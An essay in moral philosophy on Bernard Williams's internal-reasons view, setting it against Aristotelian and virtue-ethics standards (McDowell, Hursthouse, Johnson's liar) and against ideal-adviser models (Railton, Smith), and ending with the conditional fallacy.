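Finlay thinks the standard argument is too weak to be the one Williams gave. On his reading, Williams was explaining what the word "reason" means. To believe that something is a reason for A to act is to believe that it explains why A would be motivated to act if A deliberated soundly. "The fact that this is gin is a reason for him to drink it" would mean that this fact explains why he would want to drink it if he deliberated soundly.

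Philosophers at the time would have found this less strange than it sounds now. In 1963 Donald Davidson had argued that justifying an action by giving the agent's reason means explaining it by the agent's desires and beliefs. Mistakes are a problem for that view, because the man's desire for gin and his belief that the petrol is gin explain why he drinks it but don't give him a reason to. On Finlay's reading, Williams solved the problem by considering what the man would do after sound deliberation instead of what he actually does.

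If this is right, the argument about Owen no longer needs a controversial theory of motivation. The family's claim would have to mean that their military tradition explains why Owen would want to enlist, independently of anything in his psychology. But an explanation of what a person would want has to mention something about him. Finlay also thinks a reason has to be an explanation that Owen could find by deliberating. Since Owen can't find in himself even a disposition to be moved by the tradition, he has no grounds for concluding that it would move him.

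Finlay can also explain why sound deliberation is the right condition. We talk about people's reasons in order to influence them. Telling an amoralist that she would keep her promise if she cared about morality puts no pressure on her. Telling her that she would keep it if she thought clearly and had the facts right may give her pause, because she wants to think clearly.

Finlay doesn't endorse the view he finds in Williams. He admits its weakest point is the claim about meaning. He thinks a reason may explain why an action would be good in some respect, and this needn't have anything to do with what the agent would do. The Wingraves could accept that. They think there is something fine about carrying on a line of soldiers, and would think so even if they were certain Owen would never agree.

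### "If I were you"

In the 2001 postscript, Williams compares his approach to that of an informed and imaginative adviser who takes the phrase "If I were you" seriously. People often use the phrase loosely. A retired colonel who tells Owen "If I were you, I'd join up" may only be imagining himself at Owen's age. To take the phrase seriously, he must also imagine having Owen's hatred of soldiering.

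The colonel can still be useful, because he knows things that Owen doesn't. He may know that Owen will lose his inheritance if he refuses, and then it matters how much Owen cares about money. He may also have noticed that Owen wants his grandfather's respect, and can help him see other ways to earn it. The colonel's knowledge of the army can affect his advice, but his love of it can't, except as something Owen might take into account.

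Queloz connects this adviser with what Williams called the ethnographic stance. An anthropologist who lives among people with unfamiliar values can learn to think as they do, and work out what they would count as a reason, without making their reasons her own. An actor playing Menelaus does something similar with Menelaus's rage. This takes a lot of knowledge about the other person but not, Williams insisted, telepathy. People need less knowledge about themselves to deliberate on their own account, because their motives affect how a situation looks to them whether or not they could list those motives.

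The adviser's position also shows an unwelcome consequence of the view. If a man is set on revenge, the fact that his enemy will be alone tonight may be a reason for him to go round. An adviser who reasons from the man's motives has to recognise this, even if he has no intention of mentioning it. He may also find something else in the man's S that counts against going, such as a fear of prison or a memory of being forgiven, but he can't count his own decency as one of the man's motives.

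### Thinking about the world and not about oneself

Williams's condition can seem to make people self-absorbed. A woman who stops to help an injured cyclist thinks about the blood and the traffic. If she had to check that she wanted to relieve suffering before concluding that she had a reason to stop, something would be wrong with her. Brad Hooker raised a related objection in 1987, that some deliberation starts from values or requirements that people take to hold regardless of what they want.

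Queloz replies that deliberation can express a person's motives without mentioning them. Someone who thinks that every human being deserves equal consideration isn't thinking about her own desire for equality, and adding "and I happen to care about that" would distort her thought. But on Queloz's reading of Williams, she can see this as a reason only because she has certain motives. Queloz compares these motives to our eyes, which we need in order to see but which don't appear in what we see.

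Williams made the same point himself in 2001, when he wrote that an agent who thinks "that is a reason for me" neither has nor ought to have the further thought that it is a reason in virtue of his S (his subjective motivational set). The disposition in his S just is the disposition to think such things and act on them. Williams had also long criticised what he called moral self-indulgence. Someone who thinks mainly about how generous he is being, rather than about what other people need, is no longer acting as a generous person does.

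Queloz reads Williams's condition as explaining, from the outside, why people have the reasons they do, not as a rule for them to apply when making up their minds. T. M. Scanlon and many others had taken Williams to be making a normative claim about what reasons we have. Queloz thinks such a claim would have committed Williams to the self-absorption he attacked.

Owen's case suggests how reasoning can start from S even if none of its premises mention S. Owen and an eager cousin could both accept the true premise "Your family have always been soldiers". The cousin would conclude that he ought to enlist and Owen wouldn't, though neither has made a mistake. Their motives enter into the reasoning through the different weight each gives to the premise.

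Queloz's evidence also counts against part of Finlay's reading. Finlay describes a deliberator who treats her own motives as evidence of what she would do if she thought soundly. But in a passage from *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that Queloz quotes, Williams wrote that an agent's motives are expressed in her conviction about what to do and don't mainly serve as evidence for it. Finlay may still be right about what it means to say that someone else has a reason, since an adviser has to treat the other person's motives as evidence.

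A remaining worry is that understanding all this might weaken people's convictions. If I think cruelty matters only because of the motives I happen to have, I may wonder why I should go on minding it. Queloz argues that Williams's later work gives a partial answer by showing that we need some of our ways of reasoning for the sake of other things we care about. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams imagines a simple society whose members need to rely on each other for information, and explains why they would come to value truthfulness for its own sake. People who see this can go on valuing truthfulness with more confidence. As Queloz admits, this kind of explanation is unlikely to work for every ethical idea we have. It also offers nothing to someone who lacks the motives it appeals to.

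### The cruel husband

Williams described such a person. A man treats his wife badly, and someone tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her. He asks what the reason is, and the other person replies that she is his wife. He says that he doesn't care. Williams stipulates that the man isn't hiding any tenderness, isn't afraid of losing her, and has nothing else in his S that would lead him by sound deliberation to treat her better. It follows from Williams's condition that the man has no reason to stop treating her badly.

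Many readers take this as a refutation. Williams thought it sounded worse than it was, because we can still call the man cruel, selfish and inconsiderate, and say that things would be a lot better if he changed. Williams only denies that we add anything true by telling the man that he has a reason to change. In *Internal and external reasons* he had already written that the trouble with egoists "is not characteristically irrationality", and the same goes for this husband, who may reason very well.

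Nothing follows about other people's reasons either. His wife has good reason to leave him, her friends have reasons to help her, and the police may have reasons to arrest him, because these reasons depend on their motives, not his.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon replied that Williams couldn't consistently call the man cruel without also accepting that he has a reason to treat his wife better. To call someone cruel or inconsiderate is to accuse him of a deficiency, which seems to be his failure to be moved by considerations we regard as reasons, such as his wife's misery. But it is hard to see how missing those reasons could be a deficiency in him unless they were reasons for him. If they are, he has a reason to treat her better, whatever is in his S.

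Williams answers that we regard the wife's misery as a reason to stop, as would any considerate person in the husband's place, but it doesn't follow that it is already a reason for him. When we call him inconsiderate, we mean that her misery doesn't count with him as it would with them. Williams had insisted that we should learn "something special about A" from a claim about A's reasons, and that such a claim shouldn't just apply a general judgement about how people ought to behave. The word "cruel" already conveys that judgement. If "he has a reason to stop" is true of every cruel husband, whatever he is like inside, we learn nothing more about this one from hearing it.

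A person can lack something valuable without having a reason to pursue it. A man who gets nothing from music is missing a great deal, but he may have no reason to go to concerts. Scanlon can reply that nobody blames a man for being unmusical, whereas we do blame the husband. Blaming him seems to involve more than rating him poorly by a standard he has never accepted. We think his wife's misery was enough to make it true that he ought to have stopped.

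According to Williams, telling such a man that he has a reason may help to make the claim true, even if it is false when we make it. Queloz reports that Miranda Fricker has developed this idea. If the husband wants the speaker's respect, learning what the speaker expects of him may start to change what he cares about, until he does have a reason to treat his wife better. This is probably a fair description of how a good deal of moral criticism works, especially with children. But it requires the husband to want somebody's respect, and the example supposes that he cares about nothing that would help. Williams therefore has to say that this husband has no reason to treat his wife better, while Scanlon has to say that he has one he will never see.

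## The practically wise person as the standard, and Williams's charge

Philosophers who follow Aristotle can explain why the cruel husband never sees his reason to stop. He has the facts and makes no mistakes in logic, but nobody taught him as a child to care about other people's misery, and by now it may be too late for an argument to make him care. On their view, his wife's misery is still a reason for him to stop, because a practically wise person in his place would see it as one.

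Aristotle held that nobody can have practical wisdom without the virtues of character, such as courage, generosity and temperance. These virtues affect what a person notices as well as what he does about it. A generous man having lunch with a friend notices that she has ordered only soup, remembers that she has lost her job, and offers to pay. He doesn't start with a wish to be generous and then look for a chance to act on it. A mean man might also notice that she has ordered only soup, but feel relieved that the bill will be smaller.

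Asking what a practically wise person would do is therefore a substantive correction, since it relies on a view about what is worth wanting. Williams made a similar point about Aristotle, who he said based ethics on psychology and even on biology, "which means in fact that his psychology is partly ethics" (quoted in Thomas, *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*). Anyone who says that human beings need generosity to live well has already taken a view about living well. Many modern Aristotelians accept this and don't expect to prove to a stingy person, from premises he already holds, that he ought to be generous.

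### How someone comes to see a reason

In *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), McDowell uses this picture to defend external reasons. Williams had argued that Owen Wingrave could have an external reason to enlist only if correct deliberation would make him want to, whatever he wanted beforehand. McDowell grants that if Owen comes in the right way to believe a true claim about his reasons, he must have come to see the matter correctly. But he denies that Owen could come to see it correctly only by deliberating correctly.

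Most people learned that other people's pain matters by being scolded, comforted and made to share their toys, when they were too young to be persuaded by argument. Someone without this upbringing may have no motive from which to reason his way to the same concern. McDowell thinks he might still acquire it through something like conversion, and would then recognise a reason he already had.

Conversion can be secular. A nurse may think of the old men on her ward as a nuisance until she spends a night sitting with one who is dying. Afterwards she sees a patient's loneliness as a reason to stay and talk. She didn't infer this from anything she already believed. She will probably say that she ought to have seen it years ago, which makes sense only if the reason already existed then.

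Williams would suspect that she had some sympathy in her motivational set, S, from the start. The night on the ward made her imagine the old men's lives more vividly, and Williams already counts imagination as part of deliberation. Her reason is external only if nothing in her S would have led her to it, however well she imagined those lives. We rarely know this about a real person, so ordinary stories of people changing their minds don't favour McDowell as much as they seem to.

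A further question is how conversion differs from being worn down. Older soldiers may bully a recruit until he enjoys bullying others. He too comes to see things differently and may think he was blind before. McDowell can answer that the nurse now sees something true and the recruit doesn't. In saying so he takes a side on what is worth caring about, but he never promised to stay neutral on that. His argument shows at most that external reasons are possible, which is all his title asks, and the Wingraves could use the same argument on behalf of the army.

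Wang Huaping (2024), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), distinguishes what a whole person does from what goes on in her at a lower level, and argues that conversion is a different psychological mechanism from deliberation. On Wang's account, conversion produces a belief about her reasons that can move her to act without an earlier desire. If this is right, external reasons can explain actions, as Williams says reasons must. But the recruit's new beliefs move him too, so we can't use the mechanism to tell which conversions are improvements.

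### What a virtuous agent would do

The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse appeals to the same kind of ideal person as McDowell, but her concern is which acts are right, while his is reasons. On her account, an act is right if and only if a virtuous agent would characteristically choose it in the circumstances. "Characteristically" means "acting in character", so snapping at the doctor doesn't count as right just because a virtuous person with a high fever does it.

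The formula doesn't say which traits are virtues. McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, cites Hursthouse's point that consequentialists must also fill in their formula, because "do whatever has the best consequences" is no help until someone says which consequences are good. Neo-Aristotelians usually say the virtues are the traits human beings need to flourish. If they can describe flourishing without mentioning right action, the account isn't circular.

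Having a reason to do something doesn't make it right, since other reasons may outweigh that one. But a practically wise person is supposed to see all the reasons in a situation and weigh them properly, so philosophers use her as a standard both for what someone has a reason to do and for what it is right to do. An objection to one use will often apply to the other.

Part of the appeal of taking the practically wise person as the standard is that people do think this way. No rule settles when to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair, or how much to say. Someone who has to tell her may find it more helpful to ask how the kindest and most sensible person they know would do it.

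### The man who can't stop at one drink

Williams answered McDowell in his "Replies", at the end of the same 1995 volume, *World, Mind, and Ethics*. He pointed out that a sensible adult deciding what to do takes into account how he falls short of practical wisdom. Aristotle's temperate person doesn't need self-control, because his appetites are moderate. Someone who knows that he isn't temperate and that his self-control is unreliable has good reason to avoid some things that a temperate person could safely do.

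Suppose A (no longer the man with the petrol) knows from experience that if he has one drink he will have six. His colleagues are going to the pub. A temperate person in his place would go along, enjoy one glass of wine and go home, but A has a strong reason to stay away.

The standard wrongly implies that A should go to the pub for one glass. It also leaves out things he should do, such as asking a friend to look after his bank card on Fridays, because no temperate person would bother. A is therefore a counterexample to both directions of the "if and only if" in Hursthouse's criterion.

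Nieswandt and Hlobil (2018), in *Virtues for the Imperfect*, cite Williams's reply as one source of what they call the right-but-not-virtuous objection. They give the example of Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens. A fully virtuous person wouldn't yield to the Sirens and so wouldn't need the rope. Another example is someone who has rashly made two conflicting promises. She should break the less important one, but a virtuous person would never have made both.

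"A temperate person would have one glass" is true, and it ascribes nothing false to A. But the inference that A should have one glass holds only if A doesn't differ from a temperate person in any way that matters here. When we add the truth about his Fridays, the inference fails, as the argument about Sarah's promise failed when we added that someone had coerced her. In O'Neill's terms, the mistake is in the inference, which relies on an idealisation.

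### A reason that could be anyone's

Separately from the complaint about wrong verdicts, Williams objects that if reasons depend on what some "ideal type" would want, a statement about A's reasons may fail to be "distinctively" about A. He wanted such statements to relate "more closely to the actual nature of A" (quoted in Sušnik 2017, *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*).

Imagine a book of advice that correctly lists the best thing to do in every possible situation. If we look up A's situation, all we learn about A is which entry applies to him. The same entry would apply to anyone else in that situation, whatever he cared about. Williams thinks that "a practically wise person would do this" has the same fault, because it is about what the situation requires, and about A only as the person who happens to be in it.

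The complaints are independent. The book of advice is never wrong, but it still isn't distinctively about A. The statement "A would enjoy another drink" is about A, but it is a bad guide to what he should do.

An Aristotelian may reply that people often use general standards to say informative things about individuals. A doctor who tells a man that his blood pressure is too high relies on a standard for human beings. The man may not care about his health, but she has told him something about his own arteries. Similarly, someone who tells the husband "you have a reason to treat her better" could be telling him something about his own marriage.

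This reply is fair as far as it goes, but Williams never denied that general standards yield truths about people. He thought that a statement about someone's reasons must also connect with something that could move that person. "Your blood pressure is too high" can be true without any such connection, even of the sick man who, according to Williams, has no reason to take his medicine.

So a better account of temperance won't settle this complaint. McDowell thinks the husband's indifference is what stops him from seeing his reasons, and McDowell therefore has no motive to include it in an account of them. Williams thinks that once we set aside everything the husband cares about, we are describing what we would like him to be rather than his reasons. Williams's demand looks reasonable if one thinks a reason must be available to the person who has it, but it looks like a way of excusing people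 if one thinks they can be blind to their reasons, as they can be to colours.

### Reducing the distance to zero

In 2001 Williams explained why adjusting the ideal, the obvious way to deal with the man who can't stop at one drink, wouldn't work for long. In a remark that Sušnik quotes, he wrote that such problems can always arise in principle until "the distance between the actual and the imaginary improved agent" is zero.

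Suppose the improved agent is A with perfect self-control. Unlike A, he can safely have one glass, so we take away the self-control. He is still more patient than A, and could happily spend Christmas with a brother-in-law whom A would end up hitting, so we take away the patience. He is still a better judge of character than A, and could safely lend money to people A ought to refuse. Any remaining difference might matter to some decision. When no differences remain, the imaginary agent is simply A, and on Friday he would go to the pub and have six drinks, as A will.

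At that point the imaginary agent is no use as a standard, because the same improvements that gave him authority also made his example a bad one for A to follow.

The words "in principle" matter, though, because most differences between A and a wise person don't affect most decisions. If A finds a wallet in the street, he should hand it in, as a wise person would, and his drinking is irrelevant. Williams's remark shows that we can't define A's reasons as whatever a wise person in his place would act on, not that wise people are poor guides. The definition has exceptions, and to recognise them we already need some idea of what A has reason to do.

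Sušnik argues that Williams avoids this trouble, even though he too corrects people's beliefs and reasoning. A man who often makes logical mistakes has a reason to take a course in logic, though a version of him who reasoned perfectly wouldn't need one. Williams can accept this because he asks whether a sound deliberative route leads from the man's own motives to taking the course, not what a perfect reasoner would do. There may well be such a route. Sušnik adds that someone can deliberate well about what to do and still be bad at theoretical reasoning. The man also only has to avoid mistakes while working out that he makes too many on other occasions.

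Ignorance is a harder case than bad logic. Someone who doesn't know when the last train leaves has a reason to look it up, and he would lose that reason if we told him the time. But he also has a reason to leave the party at ten to eleven, which he would discover only if he knew when the train left. Williams can allow both reasons, because he requires only a sound deliberative route to each action, and the two routes needn't use the same facts. An imaginary improved agent either knows the time of the train or doesn't, so he can't be the standard for both reasons.

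### Are A's faults part of his circumstances?

Hursthouse's criterion concerns what a virtuous agent would do "in the circumstances". Including A's faults in the circumstances leads to a contradiction. A can't stop at one drink, so we would have to ask what a temperate person who can't stop at one drink would do, but anyone with that fault isn't temperate.

Sušnik reports that Richard Hare noticed a similar difficulty in 1963. When I imagine being in your shoes, Hare asked, "Are the likes and dislikes part of the shoes or not?" If they aren't, I may badly misjudge your situation, but if everything about you is part of the shoes, I seem to be imagining that I am someone else. Asking a man who is tormenting a dog how he would feel in its place may mean asking him to imagine being a dog. Discussing such cases in 1965, C. C. W. Taylor thought one solution would be a theory of personal identity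 on which two men with completely different histories and characters could be the same person, but he found it hard to imagine what that theory would be like.

We can include some faults in the standard without contradiction. A temperate person could have A's short temper, if we don't insist that he has every other virtue too. But Aristotle insisted that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues, and many of his followers agree. They would contradict themselves if they gave the wise person the fault that A needs to allow for.

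If the contradiction can be avoided, this reply deals with the wrong verdicts, but it only partly makes the standard distinctively about A. What he has reason to do would depend on his weakness for drink, but only as an obstacle to get round, like a broken leg. Williams wanted A's reasons to come from what A cares about, and on this reply they would still come from what a temperate person cares about.

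### Asking the wise person for advice

A simpler solution is to ask the wise person for advice instead of copying her. She doesn't have to be in A's situation, or imagine having his faults, to see that he should stay at home. In Homer, Circe advises Ulysses to have himself tied to the mast, though she won't be sailing with him. Philosophers who tie a person's reasons to an improved version of that person have made the same change, treating the improved version as an adviser instead of an example to copy.

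This gives the right verdict about A, and about Ulysses and the woman with two promises. It does much less to answer the complaint that the standard could be anyone's. Sušnik asks why, if an ideally placed adviser determines my reasons, the adviser has to be an improved version of *me*. Any ideally placed person would seem to do as well, and then it is unclear why the reasons should count as internal. This needn't trouble an Aristotelian, because the wise person was never meant to be A, but it confirms that Williams understood the view correctly.

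Williams's adviser and a wise Aristotelian adviser both consider A's motives, but they use them differently. Williams's adviser reasons from them. The Aristotelian adviser uses them to work out what A will manage to do and what will tempt him, but she recommends what she thinks is good for him to do. If he cares about nothing good, she treats that as a further difficulty.

### Johnson's liar

Some virtue ethicists accept that the virtuous agent is the wrong model for people trying to become better, and look for a separate account of reasons to improve. They have mostly been responding to Robert Johnson, who turned the complaint about verdicts into a general argument in *Virtue and Right* (2003).

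Johnson describes a habitual liar who wants to become honest. He starts writing down every lie he tells, so that he can think about them and have an incentive to stop. This is rather admirable, but a completely honest person would have no lies to write down. As Van Zyl puts the objection in *What About Ought?*, the liar acts rightly according to common sense, but the criterion implies that he doesn't, because no virtuous agent would be in his position.

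Nieswandt and Hlobil set the argument out roughly as follows:

1. Some acts are right for a person who isn't fully virtuous, although a fully virtuous person would never do them in any circumstances.
2. If Hursthouse's criterion is true, then whenever an act is right for someone, a fully virtuous person would do it in some circumstances.
3. So Hursthouse's criterion is false.

The difficulty extends beyond vices. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Johnson's later book, *Self-Improvement*, observes that a fully developed person would have no disposition to develop her capacities. A novice pianist should practise her scales, and it would be odd to conclude otherwise because a perfect pianist doesn't need to.

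McAleer thinks it is more useful to read Johnson as saying that the criterion is incomplete, like a system of logic that can't prove every logical truth. Aristotle's account has the same gap. He thought that someone who has done something disgraceful should feel ashamed, but he refused to call shame a virtue because a virtuous person never does anything disgraceful. It is hard to see how a theory based only on what virtuous people are like could explain why the rest of us should be ashamed.

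### Treating self-improvement separately

Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, proposes that we look at the virtuous agent's reasons instead of her acts. A virtuous person tells the truth to treat others with respect, and the liar can keep his list for the same reason, though their acts differ. According to McAleer, Tiberius adds that even virtuous people care about maintaining their characters, so they also share the liar's ideal of self-improvement.

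McAleer doubts that keeping up a virtue is enough like acquiring one. He also thinks that reasons described this broadly justify too much. In the television series *Dexter*, the main character is a serial killer who murders criminals, and his stepsister is a police detective. Both are committed to justice and to making their city safer. If the killer can appeal to the detective's reasons, sharing a virtuous person's reasons isn't enough to make an act right. Tiberius could describe the reasons more narrowly, but then the liar is less likely to share them.

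McAleer offers four solutions of his own. One, which draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson, starts from a definition of wrong acts instead of right ones, on which an act is wrong if and only if a fully vicious agent would characteristically do it. A vicious agent wouldn't try to improve, so failing to try is wrong. McAleer finds some support in Aristotle, who advised people who can't hit the mean between two vices to steer away from the worse one. For example, a coward might do well to aim at rashness.

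Nieswandt and Hlobil object that nobody could be fully vicious, because cowardice and rashness are opposite vices and the same person can't have both about the same thing. If we settle for someone who is vicious in some respects, such as a cruel man, many of the things he characteristically does, like brushing his teeth, will be perfectly all right.

Another of McAleer's solutions keeps Hursthouse's criterion and accepts that the liar's list isn't right, but says that the list is good. McAleer calls acts that are wrong but good to do "countererogatory". His example is Winston, who cuts down from two packs of cigarettes a day to half a pack. Winston shouldn't smoke at all, but his progress deserves praise. The label fits Winston better than the liar, because each cigarette Winston still smokes is bad for him, whereas writing down one's lies doesn't seem wrong at all.

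McAleer's other two suggestions change the criterion. One uses the virtue of righteousness described by the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, which McAleer thinks can support a duty to improve oneself. The other, inspired by Christine Swanton, counts an act as right if it respects, expresses or promotes virtue. The liar's list promotes honesty, so it qualifies. Swanton herself holds that an act is right if it hits the target of whichever virtue is relevant. Ulysses can't hit the target of temperance, but he hits the target of prudence by using the rope. Nieswandt and Hlobil complain that she doesn't explain how to tell which virtue is relevant, or how to combine verdicts about several virtues into a single verdict.

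Daniel Russell and Liezl van Zyl defend the criterion by narrowing what it is used for. Hursthouse distinguishes assessing an act from guiding a person. Someone caught in a tragic dilemma may do what she ought to do and still not deserve what Hursthouse calls a "tick of approval". On this reading, the criterion determines which acts deserve the tick, and guidance comes from elsewhere, such as from rules like "do what is honest" and "don't do what is cruel". The liar ought to keep his list, but doing so isn't a central case of moral excellence.

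That saves the criterion, but A can no longer use it to work out what to do on Friday, which is the use that matters here. Nieswandt and Hlobil add that the rules don't help much. If being honest means doing what a practically wise person would do, then a liar told to "do what is honest" must still work out what someone who could never be in his position would do.

All these proposals respond to the complaint about wrong verdicts, some of them well. Adding a duty to promote virtue, for instance, gives the liar a reason to keep his list. But he has that reason whether or not he wishes to be honest, so the duty doesn't answer the complaint that the standard isn't distinctively about him. Johnson's liar happens to want to improve, so on Williams's theory the reason comes directly from his own S. The two approaches give different verdicts on a liar who is content as he is.

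### What a virtuous person would do if she slipped

Nieswandt and Hlobil go back to the idea of counting faults among the circumstances and try to remove the contradiction. They think that Johnson's argument runs together two readings of "what a fully virtuous agent would do". Let V stand for being fully virtuous, C for being in the circumstances and D for doing the act, and let □→ mean "if this were so, that would be so". With slight changes of lettering, the readings are:

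(Vx & Cx) □→ Dx

Vx → (Cx □→ Dx)

On the reading with the brackets at the front, we imagine someone who is fully virtuous while she is in the circumstances. If the circumstances include being unable to resist the Sirens, there can be no such person. On the other reading, we ask what someone who is fully virtuous as things are would do if she found herself in those circumstances, even if she had lost some of her virtue by then. This involves no contradiction. A temperate woman, for example, may have definite views about what she would do if she ever found that she couldn't stop at one drink.

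If the plain arrow in this reading is a material conditional, the whole formula is true of everyone who isn't fully virtuous, whatever D is. Nieswandt and Hlobil later require that a fully virtuous person *necessarily* have the disposition in question, which avoids the problem.

Johnson argued that self-improvement, self-control and seeking advice aren't part of functioning well as a human being, because someone who functions well doesn't need them. Nieswandt and Hlobil reply that a disposition can be part of functioning well even if someone who functions well never uses it. Their example is the immune system. A healthy person is disposed to produce antibodies if she catches an infection. On their view, she never uses this disposition while fully healthy, since anyone with an infection already falls short of full health. But nobody would say that a body without it was in perfect condition,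 even if that body never caught an infection.

They also argue that a virtuous person must be capable of failing. Socrates's refusal to escape from prison deserves admiration only if he could have been tempted to escape. And someone who couldn't fail would be a poor model for people who can, just as a tightrope walker in a safety harness doesn't give much courage to someone who has to cross without one. If failure is a real possibility, a virtuous person should be ready for it. Boethius, who wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy* in prison, was partly trying to recover the hope he had lost, and that effort doesn't look like a defect in his character.

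This is the most convincing answer to the complaint about verdicts, because it explains why it is admirable to keep a list of one's lies. But Williams's remark about distance applies here too. The repair disposition has to survive the loss of the other virtues, and sometimes it won't. Suppose A has lost the ability to make sensible plans about his own weaknesses. If a once virtuous person lost that ability too, she might do nothing useful on a Friday either, yet A may still have a reason to let his sister make the plans for him. One can add a further disposition to accept help when one's planning fails, but someone could lose that too.

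Nieswandt and Hlobil's full account doesn't rely only on the virtuous agent. In it, an act is right for someone if it could result from a good practical inference of hers, such as deciding to help a neighbour because he needs help and giving it would be little trouble. An inference is good if, for a society to flourish, its people must be disposed to make it. The person must also have the right attitudes to the premises, and none of her other attitudes may defeat the inference.

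That brings the account closer to the actual A than Hursthouse's criterion does, since it depends on his beliefs and some of his dispositions. It still differs from Williams's view on the cruel husband. The husband believes that his wife is miserable and that he could stop. People in a flourishing society must presumably be disposed to move from those beliefs to stopping. So stopping seems to be right for him, and he seems to have sufficient reason to do it, although nothing he cares about would ever lead him to make that move. What follows from his beliefs is determined by the flourishing of a society he may care nothing about.

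### Virtue without an ideal

A virtue ethicist can also give up the ideal altogether. Curzer (2023) argues for what he calls realistic virtue ethics, which doesn't use a character that real people can at best approximate. He thinks ideals are unnecessary in theory and harmful as goals. The doctrines he rejects as idealisations include Hursthouse's criterion and the claim that nobody can have one virtue without the others.

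His position shows that Williams's complaint about verdicts isn't an objection to virtue ethics as such. A virtue ethicist could say that A should be more temperate, and that leaving his bank card with a friend is a sensible way to start, without mentioning anyone perfectly temperate. This also fits Williams's picture of a mature person, whose character Thomas describes as fully developed but not "perfected".

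But removing the perfect person doesn't by itself connect temperance with anything A wants. If A hates his hangovers, or is ashamed of how he speaks to his children on Saturday mornings, the connection is already there, and Williams would accept that he has a reason to change. If A doesn't mind any of it, a realistic virtue ethicist who says he has a reason to drink less is still making an external claim, even though it relies on a more modest standard.

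## One's improved self as adviser

A man who can't trust himself with one drink could ask a temperate friend what to do on Friday. He could also ask what he himself would advise if he had all the facts and never reasoned badly. This improved self starts out with the man's own memories, tastes and loyalties. If he wants the man to stay at home, his reasons are things the man already cares about, such as his children or his job. The improved self could safely go to the pub, but that doesn't matter because he is only giving advice.

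This looks like a middle way between Williams and the Aristotelians. The improved self is free of far more ignorance and confusion than the actual man could clear up by thinking, yet nobody has to decide in advance what he should end up wanting. It also suggests an answer to Sušnik's question of why the adviser should be an improved version of the same person, when any ideally placed person would seem to do. A well-informed stranger who loves sailing may want the man to take it up for the sake of the sailing, while his improved self would want this only if sailing suited something in him. This answer fails if full information would give everybody the same desires, but that claim needs a separate argument.

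### Railton's A and A+

The idea began as an account of what is good for a person. Henry Sidgwick suggested that a man's future good is what he would now want if he foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of every course open to him. Sobel points out that this confuses the man's interests with those of his fully informed self, who is a very different person. The informed self never wants more information, though learning things can be good for the rest of us. He also has a refined palate and may long for an expensive wine, but that wine need not be better for the actual man, who couldn't tell it from a cheap one.

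Peter Railton's remedy, in "Facts and Values" (1986), was to separate the actual person, A, from the improved one, A+. A+ is fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and makes no mistakes in reasoning or in choosing means to his ends. A's good consists in what A+ would want A to want, when A+ considers A's situation. So A+ can enjoy the expensive wine and still want A to want the cheap one. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Railton adds that A+ also has "the deepest sort of identification with one's fate", so his advice is bound to carry some weight.

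Sobel doubts that "want to want" is quite right. Suppose A can't sleep, and the surest way to fall asleep is to try to stay awake. A+ might want A to want to stay awake, although staying awake would do him no good. Sobel suggests asking instead what kind of life A+ wants A to have. When philosophers applied the idea to reasons, they asked what A+ wants A to *do*. That works well enough in this case, since A does have a reason to try to stay awake.

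### Setting an example and giving advice

Smith (1995), in *Internal Reasons*, distinguished two ways of using an improved self in an account of what a person, A, has reason to do. Let φ stand for any action, C for the circumstances A is in, and A+ for A as he would be if fully informed and fully rational.

Example model: A has a reason to φ in C if and only if A+ would be motivated to φ in C.

Advice model: A has a reason to φ in C if and only if A+ would want A to φ in C.

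On the example model, we ask what A+ would be moved to do in A's place, whereas on the advice model, we ask what A+, considering A's situation from outside, wants for A. Smith also holds that reasons exist only if fully rational people would converge on the same desires, but the distinction between the two models does not depend on this claim.

Michael Smith's test case adapts one of Gary Watson's. A woman loses a game of squash so badly that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would be calm and would want to walk over and shake hands, so on the example model the actual player has a reason to walk over. But if she does, she won't be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent. Her improved self, as adviser, knows this and wants her to leave the court and calm down. On the advice model, she therefore has a reason to leave and calm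 down, which is surely the better result.

The two models also disagree about whether the bad reasoner has reason to take the course in logic. His improved self has no motive to take it, so on the example model the actual man has no reason to. On the advice model he does, because his improved self can want him to take it without wanting to take it himself.

*Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) quotes a later paper in which Smith and Philip Pettit conclude that the squash player has "no reason at all" to shake hands. That seems too strong. Her opponent played well and would appreciate the gesture, which counts in favour of going over, even if the risk of a broken nose counts far more against it. Smith can allow for this because, according to Sušnik, he elsewhere bases the separate reasons for and against an action on what A+ desires, and what A should do overall on what A+ would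 advise.

### The conditional fallacy

The mistake in the example model is common, and Shope (1978) named it in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. The fallacy is to explain what is true of something by what would be true of it under a certain condition, when meeting that condition would change what one is trying to explain. Shope found the fallacy in several theories of knowledge and in Rawls's definition of "good".

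Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, gives the example of a shy chameleon. Suppose we say that a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal people who looked at it in good light. A green chameleon is sitting unobserved on a leaf. It blushes whenever anybody looks at it, so it would look red to them. The definition therefore implies that the chameleon is red now.

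The logic course shows where the example model makes the same mistake. Let R be "A has a reason to take the course", I be "A is fully informed and rational", and M be "A is motivated to take the course". With □→ again meaning "if this were so, that would be so", the model implies:

R ↔ (I □→ M)

The man has a reason to take the course only because he reasons badly. According to the model, he has this reason only if he would be motivated to go if he reasoned well. But if he reasoned well, he wouldn't need the course and so would have no motive to go. The model therefore wrongly implies that he has no reason to take it.

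The example model makes the opposite error with the squash player. If she were fully rational, she would not be furious, so walking over would not be dangerous and she would be motivated to shake hands. But that motivation is no guide for her while she is still furious. The example model can therefore both hide a reason that someone has and supply one that she would do better not to act on.

The advice model replaces M with the consequence that A would want his actual self to take the course. We still suppose that I is true, but A's actual self still reasons as badly as ever. As Suikkanen explains, making the adviser rational can't affect the circumstances of the person he advises.

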